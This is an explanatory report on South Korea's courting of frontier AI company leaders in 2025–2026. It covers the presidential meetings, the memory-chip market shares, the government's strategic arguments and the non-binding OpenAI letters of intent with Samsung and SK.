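# South Korea's courting of frontier AI company leaders, 2025–2026

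## South Korea's AI goal and the meetings with company leaders

South Korea's government wants the country to rank third in the world in artificial intelligence, behind the United States and China. Since the autumn of 2025, President Lee Jae Myung and his staff have pursued that goal partly by dealing directly with the heads of the leading AI companies. Lee has met Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the processors that AI runs on; Demis Hassabis of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The talks have produced promises, statements of intent and investment plans, and most of these involve Korean companies as well as the state.

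### The goal of third place

The ambition predates Lee's presidency. On 30 July 2024, his predecessor, Yoon Suk-yeol, met Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and prominent machine learning researcher. According to asiae.co.kr's *Yoon Meets AI Scholar Andrew Ng*, Ng told Yoon that Korea probably had great potential to become the third-largest AI power after the United States and China. Yoon spoke of Korea's strength in semiconductors and smartphones, and his science adviser, Park Sang-wook, said the next one or two years would decide whether the country succeeded in AI. Yoon then invited Ng to join an advisory group for a new national AI committee, and Ng agreed at once.

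A South Korean president was already courting well-known people in AI a year before Lee took office in June 2025. Lee, who comes from the rival party, kept the goal but courted people who sell processors, buy memory chips or finance data centres instead of a professor.

Lee's government has also written the goal into a formal programme. In *Korea's National AI Strategy*, Kim, the science attaché at the Korean embassy in the United States, shortens the goal to "G3", for "Global Top 3 AI Leader". The national AI strategy committee's action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), lists 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries, nearly all with a deadline. Its targets for 2030 are third place in AI technology and first place in physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines such as robots and vehicles.

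The plan describes the American and Chinese lead in technology, capital and market size as overwhelming, and concludes that Korea's older approach of catching up with the leaders will not be enough this time. It calls for Korea to build on its existing strengths in manufacturing and semiconductors. It also calls for the state to acquire at least 50,000 advanced AI processors by the end of 2028, but acknowledges that a stock of about that size would still be too small for third place. That shortfall partly explains why a president would spend time with the head of Nvidia.

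Which country ranks third in AI depends on the measure. Countries rank in a different order by computing power than by model quality, investment or number of users, so a government can claim progress on one measure while slipping on another.

### Who acts for Korea

Kim Yong-beom, policy chief of the presidential office, which Koreans call Cheong Wa Dae after its compound in Seoul, has announced most of the agreements with foreign companies. Lee chairs the national AI strategy committee. Its vice-chairs include the finance and science ministers, who both rank as deputy prime ministers, and the president's senior secretary for AI runs its secretariat.

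The Ministry of Science and ICT does much of the daily work. It leads on 121 of the action plan's 326 recommendations, followed by the education ministry with 32. The science ministry also signs AI agreements for the government.

Neither body makes chips or builds cars. For that the government depends on the *chaebol*, large groups of companies under the control of a founding family. Four of them matter here:

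- Samsung makes memory chips, phones and ships, and also has construction, insurance and biotechnology businesses. Its head is Lee Jae-yong, who is no relation of the president.
- SK, under Chey Tae-won, owns the memory maker SK hynix and the telephone company SK Telecom.
- Hyundai Motor Group, under Euisun Chung, makes cars and robots.
- LG makes electronics and batteries and develops AI models of its own.

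Naver is usually named alongside these four in the announcements, but it is not a family-controlled chaebol. It began as a search engine company and develops its own AI models and data centres.

The president cannot commit Samsung's chips or Hyundai's money, because the state does not own these groups, but he can try to persuade them. A deal with a foreign AI company therefore tends to involve both a Korean government that wants it and a private Korean group that has to carry it out. Much of the persuasion happens out of public view. Lee met Chung behind closed doors on 2 September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in The Korea Times' *Lee meets Hyundai Motor chief for possible investment talks* (2026), which presumed that they had discussed investment.

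### Processors, memory and data centres

An AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training the model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly to improve its output, and running it means combining them with whatever a user has typed in. Both require a huge amount of simple arithmetic, most of which a computer can do at the same time.

An ordinary processor works quickly through a few tasks at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small arithmetic circuits that work in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw video game images, and AI researchers later found that the design also suited their calculations.

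A GPU's circuits need a constant supply of numbers from memory. The standard working memory in computers is DRAM, made mostly by Samsung, SK hynix and the American firm Micron. In an ordinary computer, the DRAM sits some way from the processor and the link between them is narrow, so a GPU using such a link would spend much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, avoids this by stacking DRAM chips, wiring them together vertically and placing the stack right beside the processor, which makes the link short and very wide. HBM is still DRAM and uses silicon wafers in the same factories, so a memory maker that produces more HBM can make less ordinary DRAM unless it builds new plants.

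An AI data centre is a building that holds thousands of these processors, along with ordinary memory, storage, fast cables to link the machines and equipment to cool them. People usually describe its size by the electric power it can draw. A gigawatt, or a thousand megawatts, is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

South Korea sells memory chips to Nvidia and buys its finished processors. It could also supply chips to OpenAI and host data centres for it, and it is a market for ChatGPT.

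### What a signature commits a company to

News reports call almost all of the resulting papers "agreements" or "deals". In law they differ a good deal.

A letter of intent records that a party intends to negotiate a contract. It usually creates no duty to buy or sell, although some letters contain a few binding clauses, such as on confidentiality. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) sets out what two parties plan to do together, and governments like the form because it seldom commits a budget or needs a vote in parliament. The MOU planned between Anthropic and the science ministry is typically broad, covering AI security and the cyber industry. A supply contract fixes what one side will deliver, when, and at what price or by what formula, and a party that breaks it may owe damages. Courts look at the wording more than the title, so a document titled "memorandum" can be binding if its terms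 are definite enough, but the terms are usually vague.

Press reports can blur the difference between a letter of intent and a supply contract, as with the meeting of 1 October 2025 between Lee, Altman and the heads of Samsung and SK. Kim, in the Korea Economic Daily report *Larry Fink · Sam Altman · Jensen Huang… Lee meets 'AI big shots'*, wrote that the meeting resulted in a supply contract for memory chips. 박 (2026), in the iNews24 report *삼성 사장단 50명 만난 샘 올트먼…이재용의 'AI 경영' 속도*, wrote that Samsung signed a letter of intent that month and was still working towards supply a year later. The second account is more convincing because it names the type of document and fits what followed.

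A non-binding document can still have effects. An executive who drops a public promise to a president faces some consequences, and a chip maker may plan a factory around an order it expects. But if the order never comes, the chip maker has little basis to sue over a letter of intent.

### The meetings

The table lists the main meetings from September 2025 onwards. It includes several leaders whose companies do not build AI models, because the presidential office counts them as part of the same effort.

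| Date and place | Company leader | Outcome in one line |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, New York | Larry Fink, BlackRock | Agreement to cooperate on AI and renewable-energy infrastructure |
| 1 October 2025, Seoul | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Letter of intent on memory chips |
| 31 October 2025, Gyeongju | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Promise of priority supply of 260,000 GPUs |
| About the same time, Gyeongju | Matt Garman, Amazon Web Services | More than $5 billion of investment in data centres |
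| 5 December 2025 | Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | Talks on AI, with more meetings expected |
| 27 April 2026, Seoul | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Research partnership and plans for a campus in Seoul |
| June 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Further talks on Nvidia's work with Korea |
| 17 June 2026, Évian, France | Altman and other technology chiefs | Group lunch at the G7 summit |
| 24 July 2026, San Francisco | Altman, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hock Tan of Broadcom | Summit with $950 billion of planned long-term chip supply |
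| 30–31 October 2026, Seoul and Yongin | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Talks with Samsung and SK |

Fink and Son are on the list because of the money they can invest. BlackRock is the world's largest asset manager, and data centres and the power plants that supply them need long-term investors. The Korea Economic Daily's Kim gives no sum for the understanding Lee and Fink reached in New York. SoftBank, Son's Japanese investment group, is a large shareholder in OpenAI and controls the chip designer Arm. Kim Yong-beom, the policy chief, presented Son's visit as a continuation of the talks with BlackRock, OpenAI and Nvidia, and expected Lee and Son to meet again from time to time.

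Garman's company, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, rents out computing power. Its investment is to go into data centres in Incheon and Gyeonggi, the areas around Seoul. Tan's company, Broadcom, helps other firms design their own AI chips.

The lunch at Évian was a looser occasion than the other meetings. *혁신·AI 특별 세션에 참석한 트럼프 대통령과 이재명 대통령* (장, 2026) shows national leaders, including Donald Trump, with the heads of technology companies at a special session on innovation and AI. Lee named sharing and safety there as tasks that countries had to face together, according to *G7 참석 李대통령, 글로벌 AI기업과 업무오찬…'공유·안전' 강조* (김, 2026). The table includes the lunch mainly because Lee and Altman met there. Lee mentioned that meeting in San Francisco a month later, according to *李, 샘 알트만·젠슨 황·혹 탄 연쇄 면담..."AI 적극 뒷받침"* (서, 2026).

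It is clear who initiated only some of these meetings. Lee arranged the October 2025 meeting between Altman and the heads of Samsung and SK. The San Francisco summit was also Lee's initiative. AsiaOne's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026) names him as host of the event, which brought together AI company heads and Korean business leaders. Lee also made most of the requests in the separate talks around the summit. According to The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs, calls for greater roles* (2026), he asked Nvidia and OpenAI to play a bigger part in Korea's investment plans, and asked Anthropic for "special attention, investment and contributions". The most prominent result was $950 billion of long-term cooperation on chip supply, which 성 and 최 (2026), in *판 키운 'AI 동맹'…"韓, 대체불가한 글로벌 공급망으로"*, call the first outcome of the trip. There is less evidence about who initiated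 the meetings with Fink, Garman and Son. The Korea Economic Daily credits Lee with the results of the talks with Fink and Garman, but its article draws on a briefing by Lee's own policy chief and does not specify who made the first approach.

Altman's latest visit came at Samsung's invitation. He had planned to come in June 2026 to lecture to Samsung staff but postponed the trip for personal reasons. On 31 October he spoke with about 50 Samsung executives at a training centre in Yongin, south of Seoul. The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026) reports, citing industry sources, that he also met Chey of SK that day. Neither company published terms. 박 (2026), in *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화*, lists OpenAI's vice-president for hardware, its regional head and a regional sales executive among Altman's companions, which suggests that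 OpenAI had come to sell as well as to buy. The published accounts of the two days mention meetings with Samsung and SK but none with Lee. A year after the president had brought them together, OpenAI and the Korean groups were dealing with each other directly.

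## The presidential office's case: chips, manufacturing and talent

Altman did not need a president present to talk to Samsung and SK in October 2026, but Lee and his staff maintain that South Korea as a whole, and not only its chip makers, has something that frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models, need. They gave their reasons in several texts between November 2025 and July 2026, drawing the same conclusion from somewhat different strengths.

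### Kim's two essays

Kim Yong-beom published the fullest version of this case in June 2026, in a Facebook post he wrote while accompanying Lee on a state visit to Italy. He called it "Project Trinity", and the business daily 헤럴드경제 reported it at length. He argues that many companies design models, but no model can run without chips, electricity and data centres, and few countries can supply all of these and also put the AI to work. He concludes that strategic value comes from the infrastructure rather than the model.

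Kim argues that having semiconductors, data centres and physical AI together changes a country's position because each helps the others. A country with only chips sells parts, one with only a power grid rents out servers, and one with only factories makes other people's hardware on contract. Data centres at home would let Korean chip makers test new memory and processors in real operating conditions, and would give Korean firms experience in cooling, power management and construction. Factories would then use the AI and serve as places to train robots. Kim concedes that a data centre employs few people once it is running, and that Korea's advantage does not lie in better models.

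The argument needs more support for its step from "indispensable" to "strategic", because an indispensable product gives its supplier leverage only if buyers can't get it elsewhere. Similarly, having all three industries gives Korea an added advantage only if they work better side by side than apart. OpenAI could buy memory in Korea, build its data centres in Texas and leave robots to other companies. Joint testing of new memory is a plausible benefit of having the industries together, but Kim puts no figure on it.

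On 11 July 2026 Kim posted a second essay, about chips alone. According to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026), he called production capacity "the new national power" and defined it as the ability to supply enough advanced chips when customers need them. That takes factories, skilled workers, suppliers, power and water, as well as good technology. The companies own the factories, and Kim wrote that the state should first supply "time" by clearing delays in permits, water and power lines so that factories open sooner.

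Kim also warned that a shortage creates competitors. Customers who cannot get enough memory from Samsung or SK hynix have a reason to buy from another maker, even if its product is somewhat worse. Chinese memory makers have state support and a huge home market, so they can keep investing for longer than ordinary private firms. Memory makers used to cut prices until weaker rivals gave up, but Kim doubts this would work as well now.

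Kim's two essays are in tension. In June, he saw Korea's value in supplying what others lack, while in July he wanted to end the shortage before customers looked elsewhere. New factories would protect Korea's market share, but they would also give foreign executives less reason to visit Seoul. Kim's advice makes sense as industrial policy, but it is weaker as a way to keep leverage over OpenAI or Nvidia, because that leverage comes from the shortage he wants to end.

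### Lee's declaration and Ha's "win-win"

Lee made the case directly to the companies on 24 July 2026. In the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2026), he promised that Korea would become an "irreplaceable pillar" of the global AI supply chain. He cited a June investment plan and a network of chip plants in several regions, which he said would keep production going through any crisis.

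Lee then added an argument about demand, which is less prominent in Kim's essays. He said Korean companies and citizens take up new technology faster than others, so Korea can serve as a test bed where developers try AI in factories, cities and logistics centres. The data from that use would improve the AI, and better AI would raise productivity. The "AI for All" project, due to start towards the end of 2026, would bring AI into public services and daily life for all 50 million people. The rest of the declaration offers Korea as a hub for spreading AI to other countries and commits the country to a human-centred approach.

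Lee also admitted that the dependence is mutual. He said the best model needs a steady supply of chips, but that even the best chip creates new value only if demand for AI is strong. This describes Korea's position more fairly than "irreplaceable" does, and it allows for the possibility that AI companies will one day want fewer chips.

Ha Jung-woo, the presidential office's chief of AI future planning, had made a more commercial argument in an interview with the broadcaster JTBC in November 2025, a few days after Nvidia promised Korea 260,000 processors (Asia Business Daily, 2025). Ha said Nvidia had spent two years preparing for physical AI, needed a return on that investment, and saw Korea as a promising success story. Korea worried about competition from Chinese manufacturers and hoped that AI would keep its factories ahead. Ha called this a "win-win". He also said that, apart from pay,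 researchers left Korea because it had no GPUs for them to work with.

### What the company heads want from Korea

Of the four AI company heads, Huang has most clearly echoed the government's case. At the APEC business summit in Gyeongju on 31 October 2025, he said that very few countries combined software skills, AI technology and manufacturing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2025). He predicted that Korea would become a nation with "AI sovereignty". Ha recalled Huang similarly saying that the United States is strong in software but short of factories, Germany has excellent factories but weaker software, and Korea does well at both.

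Huang's list replaces Kim's memory chips and electricity with software. His praise may be sincere, but it also serves his commercial interest. A country that believes it can have its own AI, and run it in its own factories, needs a great many processors, and Huang announced the 260,000 on the same day.

The other three companies fit the argument only in part, judging by what they have sought or agreed to in Korea. OpenAI wants memory chips and data centre sites, which fits the part about infrastructure, but it also sells ChatGPT to consumers and businesses. Google DeepMind's plans for a research partnership and a campus suggest an interest in talent, while its parent sells cloud computing and the Gemini models. Anthropic sells Claude, largely to businesses and programmers. Lee asked Amodei for investment and attention, which suggests that Anthropic does not depend on Korea as a supplier.

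### Chips

The figures support this part of the case best. The table shows each maker's share of world revenue, as estimated by the market research firm Counterpoint Research.

| Maker | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 | DRAM, Q3 2025 | DRAM, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix (Korea) | 64% | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| Samsung (Korea) | 15% | 33% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron (United States) | 21% | 18% | 26% | 21% |
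| CXMT (China) | – | – | 5% | 9% |
| The two Korean makers together | 79% | 83% | 66% | 67% |

The HBM figures and the older DRAM figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The newest DRAM figures come from 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026). TrendForce, another research firm, reported almost the same DRAM shares for the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

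Korea dominates the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Nvidia's main AI processors need to work. Micron has less than a fifth of the market and could not replace the two Korean makers at short notice.

SK hynix's lead over Samsung was much less secure. In July, SK hynix said that rivals could not quickly copy its accumulated advantages (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*), yet Samsung's share had just risen by 12 percentage points in a single quarter. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung then overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion. Bernstein derived these figures from Korean export statistics (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*), so they are less certain than the companies' own accounts would be. TrendForce had attributed part of SK hynix's trouble to a problem with data signals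 in HBM4, the newest generation, which delayed customers' approval.

Korea's national share is the same whichever of the two Korean suppliers wins. Their rivalry gives buyers considerable bargaining power, because either supplier can overtake the other within a year.

Much of the recent boom has come from ordinary DRAM, although HBM gets most of the attention. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), citing Counterpoint's research, reports that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from DDR, the usual memory for servers and PCs, rose by 500%. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, because they need more work from ordinary processors, which use ordinary memory. AI data centres used to have about four GPUs for each ordinary processor; they now have about two, and the ratio may approach one. Demand is therefore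 spreading into ordinary DRAM, where the Korean makers face a Chinese competitor and hold two thirds of the market, compared with five sixths in HBM.

Supply cannot catch up quickly, because a memory factory usually takes two or three years to build, equip and tune until enough of its chips work. Late permits or power lines add to that time. Counterpoint expects most of the large new plants to start production only in 2028, so sellers should keep their bargaining advantage through 2027.

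#### Chinese entry

Kim was presumably thinking mainly of the Chinese maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Its revenue doubled from $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $14.6 billion in the second, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). 박 reports that CXMT kept nearly 90% of its third-quarter revenue after production costs. Profits on that scale can pay for new factories even without state help.

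Counterpoint does not list CXMT in its HBM table and expects the company's DRAM share to slip as competitors ship more HBM4. But CXMT could weaken Korea's position without selling any chips to OpenAI. Each phone or PC maker that turns to Chinese memory leaves Samsung and SK hynix with more capacity for data centres, which eases the shortage. Kim's warning about shortages has started to come true at the cheaper end of the market, where the smaller Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond are already growing fast by serving customers the three largest makers no longer have room for.

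#### A fall in prices

Rising prices drove the boom far more than rising output did. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was close to $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while the volume of memory shipped grew by only about 4%. Samsung and SK hynix together took in about $128 billion that quarter, three times the roughly $42 billion that the whole world market had been worth a year earlier.

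Memory prices have historically fallen as sharply as they rose, because makers build factories while prices are high and the new output arrives all at once. The cycle may be milder this time because, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, large buyers increasingly sign long-term supply agreements. TechInsights forecasts about $1.7 trillion of DRAM operating profit for the three big makers from 2026 to 2028. TrendForce already sees price rises slowing, partly because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases.

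Counterpoint analyst Choi Jeong-ku says buyers now care more about securing supply than about negotiating price. If demand is weak when the new plants open in 2028, buyers would go back to negotiating price, and nobody would need to court the Korean makers, even if those companies still held two thirds of the market.

### Manufacturing

South Korea has more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 1,012 per 10,000 workers in 2023, compared with 470 in China, 429 in Germany and a world average of 162. China has several times as many robots in total because its workforce is much larger.

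Most of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement, such as a weld on a car body, and do not need AI in the sense that Kim and Huang mean. A high count shows that Korean companies know how to automate factories and can afford to, which would help them introduce smarter machines, but not that Korea is ahead in building those machines.

The stronger reason to care about factories is data. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but there is no comparable stock of recordings of machines handling objects. A useful recording has to combine camera footage, motor commands, the forces the robot met and whether the task succeeded. Developers fill part of the gap with computer simulations, but these tend to get friction, soft materials and worn parts wrong. A factory repeats the same tasks all day and inspects the results, so it can provide real attempts along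 with a record of which ones failed. This is the reasoning behind Kim's claim that Korea's advantage lies in having places to train robots at scale.

The value of such data is uncertain. A robot would learn little more from a million identical welds than from the first thousand. It needs varied data, which is more likely to come from new kinds of robots trying new tasks, or from sensors on human workers, than from the robot arms that the federation counts. What a robot learns on one production line may also not apply to another.

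The recordings would belong to Samsung or Hyundai and would contain trade secrets such as defect rates and production methods. Hyundai controls the robot maker Boston Dynamics and may well prefer to keep its data for its own machines. Lee can invite foreign companies to use Korea as a test bed, but they would need permission from each factory's owner.

Politics would make it hard for American AI companies to train robots in Chinese factories, so Korea competes mainly with Japan, Germany and the United States. The presidential office's argument has some merit here, because Korea has many advanced factories close together, is friendly to the United States, and has a government that wants robots to be trained there.

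### Talent

The talent figures look good for Korea's universities and much less good for its companies. *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment's China centre in September 2026, tracks where top AI researchers come from and where they work. 이 (2026) reports in *최상위 AI 인재, 美보다 中 택했다… 한국은 4위로 부상* that Korea has risen to fourth place as a workplace. China and the United States are far ahead, with 40.6% and 34.2% of these researchers in 2025, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. All other countries share the remaining quarter.

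Another count puts Korea third. The Economist grouped papers' first authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning, by where they worked. China had 2,152, the United States 1,810, South Korea 244 and Britain 230, according to the figures reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Korea's total was about a ninth of China's and 14 more than Britain's.

Universities account for much of the rise. KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, climbed from 15th to third among research institutions in the Carnegie study, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). About 77% of the top researchers who took their first degree in Korea now work there. But 이데일리's *“한국 AI 인재 77% 국내에 남았는데”…KAIST 3위, 기업은 ‘0’* (2026) reports that no Korean company is among the top 30 institutions. The chaebol that the government relies on to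 carry out its agreements employ too few of these researchers to make the list.

Wider groups of workers give a gloomier picture:

- About 16% of AI specialists who have worked in Korea now work abroad, according to 이귀전 (2026), in *더 큰 연구 무대·보상 찾아 해외로…한국 AI 인재 유출 비상*.
- The same article reports that more than seven in ten people in their twenties who work in Korea with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering are considering a job abroad within three years.
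- One in three graduates of state-funded master's and doctoral programmes in AI has not found work, and more of them are moving abroad, according to 이데일리's *정부가 키운 AI 석·박사 3명 중 1명 미취업…해외 이동도 늘어* (2026).

These numbers are compatible with the 77% because they describe different people. The Carnegie study covers a small elite, while the seven in ten who are considering a move work in every field of science and engineering and may not leave. The unemployment figure is the most awkward for the government, since Korean companies report a growing need for AI staff. Either the programmes teach the wrong skills or the companies want experience that new graduates lack.

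Ha's remedy was more GPUs, which probably helps people who train large models. It does little about the low starting pay, rigid hierarchies and endless paperwork that young scientists complain about in The Korea Times' *Korean researchers seek opportunities overseas despite record funding* (2026).

South Korea also produces few notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts five in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China. The head of the index advises Korea to build models for particular industries rather than compete with the two leaders on very large general ones (김, 2026, *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"*). This matches Kim's view that Korea is stronger at using AI than at designing the best model.

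Talent is also the easiest of the three strengths for a foreign company to take without giving much in return. Unlike a chip plant, a good researcher can move to San Francisco, or stay in Seoul and work for an American employer.

### Who holds the bargaining power

Samsung and SK hynix are private companies that want revenue, so they would sell memory to OpenAI and Nvidia even if Lee had never met Altman or Huang. A foreign buyer therefore owes the Korean government nothing for the chips. The government collects taxes on the profits, but it would collect those without any summits.

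South Korea's export controls give it little leverage over memory sales to American companies, because a threat to stop the sales would not be believable. Samsung and SK hynix would lose some of their best customers, and both depend on American software and machinery to make their chips. South Korea also relies on the United States for its defence and on Nvidia for processors. Two days after Nvidia's promise, Donald Trump told CBS that nobody outside the United States would have the most advanced chips. He was answering a question about China, but The Asia Business Daily noted concern that his words might also affect allies such as South Korea.

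Lee has assured companies in his declaration that Korean supply will let them keep building under any circumstances. Even hinting at an interruption would undermine the reliability that South Korea is offering.

The government also cannot easily make Samsung and SK hynix act together. Their combined 83% of HBM revenue is close to Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors, roughly 90%, but Nvidia is a single company that sets its own prices, while the two chip makers are fierce rivals. If they agreed on terms, they would risk prosecution. Both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices.

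Kim's July essay contains the best reply to these objections. Chips made in 2026 would sell without the state's help, but many of those made in 2029 will come from factories that do not exist yet. How soon those factories open depends on permits, water and power lines, which the government controls or strongly influences. An AI company that plans its data centres years ahead therefore has good reason to want a president who will speed up the work.

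A shortage also gives political favour some value. Where a long-term agreement caps the price, a chip maker may not have enough memory for every customer willing to pay the maximum. It then has to choose between them on other grounds, such as the length of the relationship or the size of future orders. The president's support for one customer could decide that choice, and he can also bring the parties together, as he did for Altman in October 2025. Such favours leave little evidence, so it is hard to tell how often they matter.

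This reply shows that the state has something to add, but not as clearly that it could refuse to help. Lee's government wants new chip factories for the jobs, exports and tax revenue, and it would speed up their construction even if OpenAI never built anything in Korea. Altman therefore has little need to offer anything in return for that help.

The government has more freedom with benefits that it can give to one company instead of another. It can decide which data centres get scarce grid connections and tax breaks, who may use public data, and whose models the ministries buy. "AI for All" could become the largest of these benefits if the government opens it to foreign suppliers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell products that are similar enough for a government to choose among them, and Naver, SK and LG offer Korean alternatives. Korea would therefore lose little by refusing one of the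 three American companies, so a threat to do so would be believable.

South Korea's appeal to AI companies has limits. Its market of fifty million people is good but small by world standards, and other countries also offer land, power and eager customers. Chip buyers have the most reason to please Korea while memory is scarce, probably until 2028. A company that promises a data centre today in the hope of better access to chips may feel less bound by that promise once it can buy memory anywhere.

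## OpenAI: memory chips and planned data centres

Stargate, which Donald Trump announced in January 2025, is a planned $500 billion programme to build AI data centres. OpenAI leads it with partners including SoftBank and the software company Oracle. Data centres on that scale need more memory than any one chip maker can easily supply, so Altman went to Seoul on 1 October 2025 to bring both Samsung and SK into the programme. OpenAI signed documents that day with six Korean companies and the science ministry.

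### What OpenAI and its Korean partners signed

Lee received Altman at the presidential office with Lee Jae-yong of Samsung and Chey of SK. Samsung and SK held their signings at their own head offices, and the government is a party only to the ministry's memorandum.

| Korean party | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Letter of intent | HBM for Stargate |
| SK Telecom | MOU | A data centre in the south-west of Korea |
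| Samsung Electronics | Letter of intent, shared with the three companies below | Memory for Stargate |
| Samsung SDS | The shared letter, plus a reseller agreement | Design and operation of data centres; sale of ChatGPT to Korean companies |
| Samsung C&T, Samsung Heavy Industries | The shared letter | Floating data centres |
| Science ministry | MOU | Data centre sites outside the Seoul area, AI in the public sector, training, start-ups |

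Samsung (2025) called its document a letter of intent, and SK Group (2025) used the same term for SK hynix's, so press reports of a supply contract were wrong. Samsung SDS, the group's computing services company, signed a more ordinary commercial agreement that lets it sell ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, to Korean firms. The builder Samsung C&T and the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries agreed to work on data centres that float at sea, which would need no land and cost less to cool. Samsung conceded that such centres were still rare because of their technical complexity.

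Most details of the plans for data centres on land came from Kim Yong-beom. He said at a briefing that OpenAI would build one centre with Samsung in Pohang, a steel-making city on the east coast, and another with SK in South Jeolla, a province in the south-west, according to *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Korea* (Son, 2025). Each would start at 20 megawatts. He also said that OpenAI planned joint ventures with the two groups, according to *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (Reuters, 2025).

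OpenAI had only agreed to study the data centres that Kim Yong-beom had announced as a plan. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it would "explore" a data centre with SK Telecom and "assess" opportunities for more capacity with the Samsung companies, and that the ministry's memorandum was for evaluating sites.

The two planned OpenAI centres were also small. Each would start at 20 megawatts, enough for perhaps 10,000 of the most powerful AI processors. In June 2026 the government announced a national plan for 18.4 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2035, Kim Jeong-hoon of the news outlet Edaily reported. The two sites' combined initial capacity would be about 0.2% of that.

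### What each side offered

- OpenAI offered a forecast of how much memory it would want, a place for Korean companies in Stargate, and a study of data centre sites. It also promised the ministry help with start-ups and with AI in the public sector.
- Samsung and SK offered to expand memory production and to help design, build and run data centres. They also agreed to look at using OpenAI's products in their own offices.
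- The government offered Lee's backing and its help with sites. Kim Yong-beom said South Korea was open to helping finance Stargate if needed, and hinted at easing the rules that keep industrial and financial capital apart.

OpenAI can give a forecast for free, but a new memory factory costs its owner many billions of dollars. The government did get one specific concession, according to Kim Yong-beom, who said it had persuaded OpenAI to put the data centres in outlying regions instead of around Seoul. This fits the Lee government's aim of spreading AI investment across the country.

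South Korea was also a large market for OpenAI. ChatGPT had more than 20 million monthly users there by August 2025, and the country had more paying subscribers than any other except the United States. An agreement with the ministry and a reseller in the Samsung group could help OpenAI sell to Korean companies and public bodies, whatever happened with the chips.

### The 900,000 wafers

Memory makers build their chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold hundreds of chips. They measure a factory's output in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production each month. Nearly all accounts of the October agreements give a figure of 900,000 wafers, but they differ on whether it is monthly or yearly, and on whether the wafers are for HBM or for DRAM in general.

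Reuters reported that Kim Yong-beom said OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers in 2029, which reads like a total for the year. OpenAI, Samsung and SK Group all gave the figure as a monthly rate. The Korean business daily 매일경제, in *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI*, combined the two accounts, reporting up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. The monthly reading is almost certainly right, because all three companies used it, and 2029 is probably when OpenAI expected its demand to reach that level.

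Whether the 900,000 wafers are counted per month or per year changes the size of the plan by a factor of twelve. 凤凰网's *奥特曼突访韩国会见三星SK高管 为星际之门锁定HBM产能* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that 900,000 wafers a month would be about 40% of world DRAM output. New Kerala's *Samsung SK hynix Supply OpenAI 900000 DRAM Wafers Monthly* puts the share at 60% of world capacity. These shares imply world totals of about 2.25 million and 1.5 million wafers a month, respectively.

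| Reading of the figure | Wafers per month | Share of a world total of 2.25 million a month (Bloomberg's 40%) | Share of a world total of 1.5 million a month (New Kerala's 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 every month | 900,000 | 40% | 60% |
| 900,000 over one year | 75,000 | 3.3% | 5% |

The two percentages may come from the same data. Samsung and SK hynix have about two thirds of the world DRAM market by revenue, and two thirds of 2.25 million wafers is 1.5 million. New Kerala's 60% could therefore be OpenAI's share of the two Korean companies' output, mislabelled as a share of the world total. This is a guess, because revenue is only a rough guide to wafer output. The 40% figure is still the better one to use because it comes from a named estimate.

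The disagreement over HBM is partly about wording, because HBM is a form of DRAM and a wafer of HBM chips is also a DRAM wafer. SK Group described all 900,000 as demand for HBM, counted in DRAM wafers. Lee also spoke of a letter of intent on HBM, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Sam Altman*. Samsung wrote of OpenAI's demand for memory and offered its whole range of DRAM. The figure is clearly a count of DRAM wafers, but the companies' statements conflict on how many of them would become HBM.

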